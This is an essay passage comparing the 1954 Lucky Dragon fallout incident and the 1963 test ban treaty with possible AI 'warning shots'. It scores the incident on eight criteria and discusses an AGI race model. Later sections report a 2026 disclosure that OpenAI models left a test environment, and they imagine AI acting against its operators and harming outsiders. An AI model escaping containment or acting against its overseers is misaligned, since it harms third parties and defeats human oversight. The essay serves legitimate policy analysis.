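Historians and campaigners have explained the treaty in several ways. Reed (2024), in *Seismic Impact*, which draws on Lawrence Wittner's history of the disarmament movement, credits scientists and citizens who publicized the danger of fallout and put pressure on governments. Lakey (2023), in *How a crew of peace activists challenged the nuclear arms race*, credits the crew of the Golden Rule, a small boat that set sail for the American test site in the Pacific in 1958. Lakey, who as a teenager joined a picket supporting the crew, writes that they started a movement that forced the US government to sign. He also concedes that nobody can show that a protest like that led directly to the treaty.

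Government records support a weaker version of this claim. In April 1958 Secretary of State Dulles warned his advisers that the United States could lose major allies if it refused arms control, and he named Japan, Germany and Britain. He may well have included Japan because of the 1954 incident. He also asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". In 1962 Kennedy worried that someone would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada. Khrushchev thought a ban that still allowed underground tests would satisfy world opinion.

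But public pressure doesn't explain the timing well. It was already strong in 1958, and Khrushchev defied it in 1961. It also sometimes made a partial ban harder to reach. In January 1959 John McCone, Lewis Strauss's successor as AEC chairman, proposed banning only atmospheric tests for the time being. Dulles replied that the United States had to keep asking for a complete ban, even if it had only a one in a hundred chance of getting it, because otherwise the Soviets could walk out and leave Washington with the blame.

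Research on fallout gave the campaign much of its force. The AEC publicly denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised doubts, especially about strontium-90 in food. In the 1960s its scientists also closely studied radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid. This work helps explain why official reassurances stopped persuading people. The effect of the research on the negotiations is harder to find. In the documents that Burr and Montford selected, officials argue about earthquakes far more than about strontium.

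Fear of nuclear war fits the treaty's timing better. The Option Space treats the treaty as one of the first responses to the Cuban missile crisis, along with the hotline between Moscow and Washington. Khrushchev's letter accepting inspections came less than two months after the crisis. But talks in January 1963 failed, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer. The crisis gave both leaders a reason to want a treaty, but they still needed one they could sign without settling their dispute over inspections.

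Other documents point to China, which was then building its first bomb, as a reason for the treaty. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes Kennedy telling his National Security Council in January 1963 that "our primary purpose" in the test ban talks was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. In July he instructed his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and replied that countries became more restrained once they had the bomb.

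The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing may still explain why Khrushchev acted when he did. In June the British ambassador in Washington predicted that a test ban would depend on the outcome of upcoming talks between Soviet and Chinese leaders. Those talks broke down in July, at about the time Harriman arrived. After that, Khrushchev had less to lose by signing a treaty that China hated. But a partial ban was a weak way to stop China from getting the bomb. China could refuse to sign, and some of Kennedy's advisers, who thought the ban "worth a try", recognised that a country could develop weapons by testing underground.

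Moscow was more worried about a West German bomb. The Soviets objected to an American plan for a NATO missile fleet, the multilateral force, which would have given West Germany a share in decisions about nuclear weapons. Lahti, in a doctoral thesis, reports Marc Trachtenberg's argument that many senior figures in Washington had also become anxious about German nuclear ambitions by the summer of 1962. Lahti contrasts this with the view of Alastair Buchan, a contemporary, that the Americans had mistaken a demand for status and consultation for a demand for weapons. Harriman wrote to Kennedy in January 1963 to recommend an understanding with Moscow that would cover both Germany and China.

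The records are stronger evidence of this concern than of a bargain over Germany. Kennedy considered giving up the multilateral force, but his secretary of state objected. West Germany was unhappy about the Moscow talks for another reason. Time's *Cold War* reported its fear that a treaty would raise East Germany's diplomatic standing. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but Harriman judged, in his report in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, that Khrushchev would sign the test ban without one.

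These explanations are mostly compatible, and one remark by Harriman connects two of them, great-power strategy and public pressure. He believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". Refusing to sign could embarrass China only because the campaign had built up public concern about testing around the world.

### What the Lucky Dragon contributed

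The fear of fallout may well have been necessary for this treaty. Without that fear, a ban that still allowed both sides to test underground would have offered the public little, and signing it would have put little pressure on other countries. The Lucky Dragon incident itself is much less likely to have been necessary. Later hydrogen bomb tests were putting strontium-90 into milk, and researchers would have found it there even if no tuna boat had sailed near Bikini. The incident also had nothing to do with the crisis in Cuba or the Chinese bomb programme.

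The incident contributed to the treaty, most clearly at the start of the debate over a test ban. Nehru called for a halt to testing within five weeks of Bravo. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his advisers that accepting a moratorium could "put [the Russians] on the spot". Those early discussions failed, but they made a test ban an option that governments kept returning to. The incident probably brought the debate forward by a few years, but it had little effect on when the debate ended.

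The incident may also have influenced the kind of ban that people would accept. The ash that made the crew ill also revealed the bomb's design. Atmospheric tests were the ones that frightened the public, and governments could detect them without inspectors. This was lucky for the campaign, because the most popular part of its demand was also the easiest to verify.

### What the treaty changed

The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that underground explosions are allowed if no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory. A member can withdraw if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject endanger its supreme interests. The White House needed this clause to win over the Senate.

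The three original members stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China never signed, and saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy. Burr and Montford and Kimball and Boese give these counts:

| Period | Countries | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1958 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 231 in the atmosphere |
| 1962 | The same three and France | 178 of all kinds |
| After the treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | None in the atmosphere; underground tests for three more decades |
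| Mid-1960s to 1974 | France, in the South Pacific | 50 in the atmosphere |
| 1964–1980 | China | 23 in the atmosphere |

Seventy-three atmospheric tests after 1963 is a large number, but it is less than a third of what the three original members had set off in six years. The effect is visible in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that an explosion makes when its neutrons strike nitrogen in the air:

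- nitrogen-14 + neutron → carbon-14 + proton

By the mid-1960s the tests had nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere. The treaty cut off most of the new supply, and the amount fell for decades as the oceans and living things absorbed the excess. The health benefit was probably considerable. A study by American health agencies, completed in 2001, tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

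The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes how American and Soviet underground tests sometimes vented radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders. It also describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared both governments public criticism over possible breaches of the treaty.

The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Underground testing increased after 1963, as EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes, and most of the 1,030 tests the United States has carried out were underground. Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the treaty by promising them a vigorous underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. The AEC also kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests, an arrangement that lasted until 1993. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had pointed out in 1962 that an atmospheric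 ban would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

The arsenals did not shrink either. The United States had about 32,000 warheads by the mid-1960s, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). Reed reports that the world total peaked at 63,000 in 1985 and had fallen to roughly 12,500 by 2024.

Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban by reducing fallout and putting the explosions out of sight. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

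In 2026, restraint on nuclear testing therefore rests largely on voluntary moratoria. *Major Powers Stopped Nuclear Tests in 1998* (Kwong, 2024) counted North Korea as the only country to have tested since 1998, but Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the 1996 treaty in 2023. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) recounts that in November 2025 President Trump said the United States would test again and President Putin said Russia would follow if it did, but the US energy secretary said no nuclear explosions were planned "at this time".

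## What the incident can and cannot teach about an AI warning shot

Writers on AI often draw on nuclear history but have hardly used the Lucky Dragon as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The physicist Michael Nielsen comes closest to using the case, in *Which Future?* (2026), but his point is about prediction rather than protest or treaties. Bravo's designers overlooked lithium-7, and he treats their mistake as an example of a danger in nature that excellent scientists failed to foresee. He adds that physicists had checked in 1946 whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and he is glad that lithium was the calculation they got wrong. (He also calls Bravo the first full-scale thermonuclear test, but that was Ivy Mike.)

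Writers who want a nuclear example of a warning usually choose an event other than the Lucky Dragon incident. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* uses the Cuban missile crisis, and *AI Hiroshima* uses the bombing of 1945. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. General studies of warning shots favour Chernobyl, which led to two international conventions within five months, and the ozone hole, which scientists reported two years before governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

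Those treaties required less of governments than a halt to AI development would. The Chernobyl conventions covered warning other countries of an accident and helping them after one, and chemical companies already had substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The test ban is a harder and more relevant case, because it required rival powers to restrict work on a technology that each wanted for military advantage.

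### Scoring the Lucky Dragon on eight criteria

AI safety researchers have drawn up eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. The Lucky Dragon incident does well on most of them:

| Criterion | What it asks | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Is such an event plausible? | Pass | The tests took place near fishing grounds, and fallout reached many other boats |
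| Timely | Does it come while prevention is still possible? | Pass for fallout, uncertain for the arms race | Most atmospheric tests were still to come, but the United States already had a working hydrogen bomb |
| Visceral | Does it make a strong impression? | Pass | Burns, hair loss, a death and contaminated food |
| Sudden | Does it happen quickly enough to create a shared moment? | Pass | Five hours of falling ash, then a front-page story |
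| Unexpected | Does it make people reconsider their beliefs? | Pass | The boat was outside the declared danger area |
| Attribution | Is the cause hard to deny? | Pass | Japanese laboratories had the ash |
| Backlash | Does it turn people against the technology? | Pass in Japan, uncertain in the United States | Millions of Japanese signed petitions, while Washington kept testing |
| Response availability | Is a workable policy ready, with people to argue for it? | Uncertain | Nehru soon proposed a halt, but nobody had an agreed way to police one |

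The incident meets the attribution criterion, which is impressive because the agency responsible, the AEC, tried to play the event down. Distillations reports that the AEC at first called the test "routine" and said that any exposure was of no concern. It could not maintain that position against the physical evidence.

Hindsight makes some of these scores too generous. The backlash looks predictable now because we know about the petitions that followed. An observer in February 1954 could have predicted that fallout would reach a fishing boat, but not that the crew would bring some of it home in a pouch.

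Even with these scores, the treaty took more than nine years. The criteria mostly describe how strongly the public will react, and a strong public reaction doesn't make rival governments agree. The eight criteria leave out two conditions that helped after Chernobyl. Both sides in the Cold War trusted the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could draft the conventions at once, and the Soviet Union had political reasons to cooperate. In 1954 the agency did not exist, and neither superpower would accept the other's terms.

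The delay can be partly explained by the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of a "policy window", a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, so that large changes can pass. The National Security Archive credits Bravo's effects on people and trade with helping to start the movement that led to the treaty, so the incident supplied the problem. Negotiators had a workable solution by 1959, when the West first offered a ban that needed no inspectors, but the politics did not become favourable until 1963.

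### Which AI incidents would do as well

A pandemic started with the help of AI would shock people at least as much as the ash did, but it would be very hard to trace to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a virus might not carry any sign that an AI model helped design it. The best evidence would be the culprit's exchanges with the model, but the company running the model might not have kept them, or might prefer to hide them. A careful culprit would run a downloaded model on private computers, so no company would have a record. Governments would also want AI to help develop vaccines, so the disaster could increase support for the technology.

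An AI-assisted attack on fuel, power or water supplies would be easier to trace to AI, because an automated attacker can work faster than any human team could. Past attacks without AI show what the public notices. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, and caused shortages and panic buying without damaging the pipeline. A 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours was more sophisticated, but few people outside the security field remember it.

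However, cyberattacks may not be sudden or surprising enough to serve as a warning shot. If they get slightly worse each year, people may get used to them. Military robots have already followed this pattern. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, and the news caused no worldwide alarm. Armies also have an obvious reason to want more of these machines, since they can send them instead of soldiers.

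The closest AI counterpart to the Lucky Dragon would be a system that acted against its operator's wishes and harmed an outsider. No human attacker could be blamed, and the victim would have evidence that the company did not control. In CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties, while incidents confined to their own systems can stay hidden. Similarly, the fishermen took their ash to Japanese scientists, while the Marshall Islanders' doctors worked for the government that had exposed them.

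### Objections to the comparison

After an AI disaster, people may blame whoever misused the system. If a hostile government used AI to attack a power grid, people would mostly be angry at that government. Bravo had no separate user to blame, because the United States built the bomb, chose the site and set it off. Blaming the user does not have to protect the maker, though, because a public that wants hackers in prison can also want limits on the tools they use.

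The objection that governments may respond to an AI disaster with more AI is harder to answer. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in 2025 that attackers had used Claude to carry out most of a cyber operation automatically. It argued that the abilities that made the attack possible also made Claude crucial for defence. More hydrogen bombs, by contrast, would not have reduced the contamination from fallout. This difference weakens the comparison, especially for cyberattacks and pandemics, where defenders have good reasons to use AI.

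Public anger could also restrict the wrong part of the technology. CNAS cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. The CNAS article presents this fall as harmful and warns that a similar loss of trust would stall American AI. The same figure might encourage people who want AI development to slow down, but public fear restrained power stations while the world's nuclear arsenals were still growing in the early 1980s. A backlash against AI could likewise stop a hospital from buying a diagnostic system without affecting a military laboratory.

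Nine years may also be too long to wait. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are right, a treaty that took as long as the test ban would not be in place until around 2035, too late to prevent the disaster.

Preparation could shorten the delay. Before a crisis, researchers could develop ways to check what AI systems companies and countries are training, so that governments don't have to argue for years about how to verify this, as they did about detecting nuclear tests. But preparation would not have persuaded Khrushchev to sign any earlier, and an AI agreement might have to wait for a similar change in relations between rivals.

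A treaty may also ban the visible harm but let the arms race continue, as the test ban did. A similar AI agreement might require companies to keep their models out of other people's computers but let them build ever more capable models in private. Such an agreement could still be worth having, as the test ban was, but it would do little about any danger from the most capable models themselves.

### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

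Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical argument that a race can continue after a warning shot, even when everyone understands the danger. The model has two rivals who are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people do. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

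- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, and S is the share of it that the follower gets. π is the probability that the AI is safe, D is the cost of a disaster to each side, and I is what the leader spends. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a global disaster hurts the follower just as badly as the leader. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes it:

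- advantage of leading: (1 − 2S)πV − I

Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Suppose the prize is worth 100 and goes entirely to the leader, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and deploying it costs 10:

| Cost of disaster to each side | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 − 20 − 10 = 50 | −20 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 | −200 | 70 |

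When the disaster is ten times as bad, the leader expects a heavy loss but is still 70 better off than the follower. Tan calls the range of prize values where this happens the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 if the disaster's damage is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 if it is 1,000. A worse disaster therefore creates more situations in which each side rushes into a gamble it expects to lose.

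A warning shot can even speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose each side thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. The advantage of leading is then 80 if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 170 if it would mean a loss of 1,000. The advantage grows because each side thinks a disaster is 10 percentage points more likely if its rival leads, so fearing the disaster more gives it a stronger reason to lead.

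The argument depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy the AI. If neither side did, both would get zero, which is far better than −130 or −200. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In their model, the two sides choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. The two models have different implications for warning shots largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether the race can still be called off.

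Tan also assumes that a warning shot changes beliefs about how bad a disaster would be, but it could instead change beliefs about how likely one is. If the accident convinced both sides that the AI had only a 10 per cent chance of being safe, the expected prize would fall from 80 to 10, and the advantage of leading would disappear. A warning shot that reveals how poorly developers control their systems could therefore slow the race more than one that only shows how much damage an AI can do.

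Tan accepts that a warning shot could work in one way, by leading governments to change the payoffs. They could penalize only the leader if its AI proved unsafe, and in the example a penalty above 350 would make it better to follow than to lead. They could also require the winner to share the prize, and an equal split would leave the leader 10 worse off than the follower. Either measure would need an authority that both rivals obeyed, which is hard to arrange when the rivals are the United States and China.

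The test ban fits this model poorly. Each atmospheric test added to the fallout, so a country that stopped testing spared its own people some of the harm even if its rival continued. No single test could win the arms race. Both sides could also move their tests underground, which preserved most of the military benefit and caused much less shared harm. In Tan's terms, the treaty reduced D and left V almost unchanged. It is therefore weak evidence that fear of a common disaster can stop a race for a decisive prize.

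Tan's own nuclear comparison is about war. A country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. This helps explain why governments did not use their hydrogen bombs, but not why they agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere.

AI may have no equivalent of the underground test. A company can keep a powerful model out of public view by not releasing it, but the model could still escape or cause harm.

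### The response to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS called the event a warning shot.

The 2026 incident scores higher on response availability than the 1954 one, when campaigners had a demand but no practical plan for enforcing it. Two days after the 2026 disclosure, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a House proposal to let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. A bill to make companies report serious AI incidents had been before the House since June. Scanlon and Egan supported mandatory reporting, including for models that companies use only internally, and more money for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British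 counterpart.

It scores lower on visceral impact, since it had no injured crew or frightened shoppers. The Senate seems to have responded more to Coxon's resignation. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes growing concern in Congress after the incidents, but cites sources close to the negotiations who said the resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) also links the growing alarm to the resignation, and reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide after heads of leading companies called for slower development.

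There were several competing proposals by mid-September. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

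Campaign groups also used the summer's events to make specific demands. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen cited the incidents and whistleblowers' accounts in a letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

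The White House chose a voluntary agreement that created no new legal requirements. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

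Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Mascellino observes more narrowly that the wording on hacking followed disclosures by three of the companies that signed. Neither journalist quotes an official who gives the July incident as the reason, and by September the resignation and Congress were also pushing the White House to act. The incidents very probably influenced what the accord covers, but it is harder to tell whether the accord would exist without them.

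The accord resembles the test moratorium of 1958 more than the treaty of 1963, because the parties can abandon it without breaking any law. But the moratorium covered rival governments and lasted nearly three years, whereas the accord covers six American companies and does not limit how capable their models may become. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".
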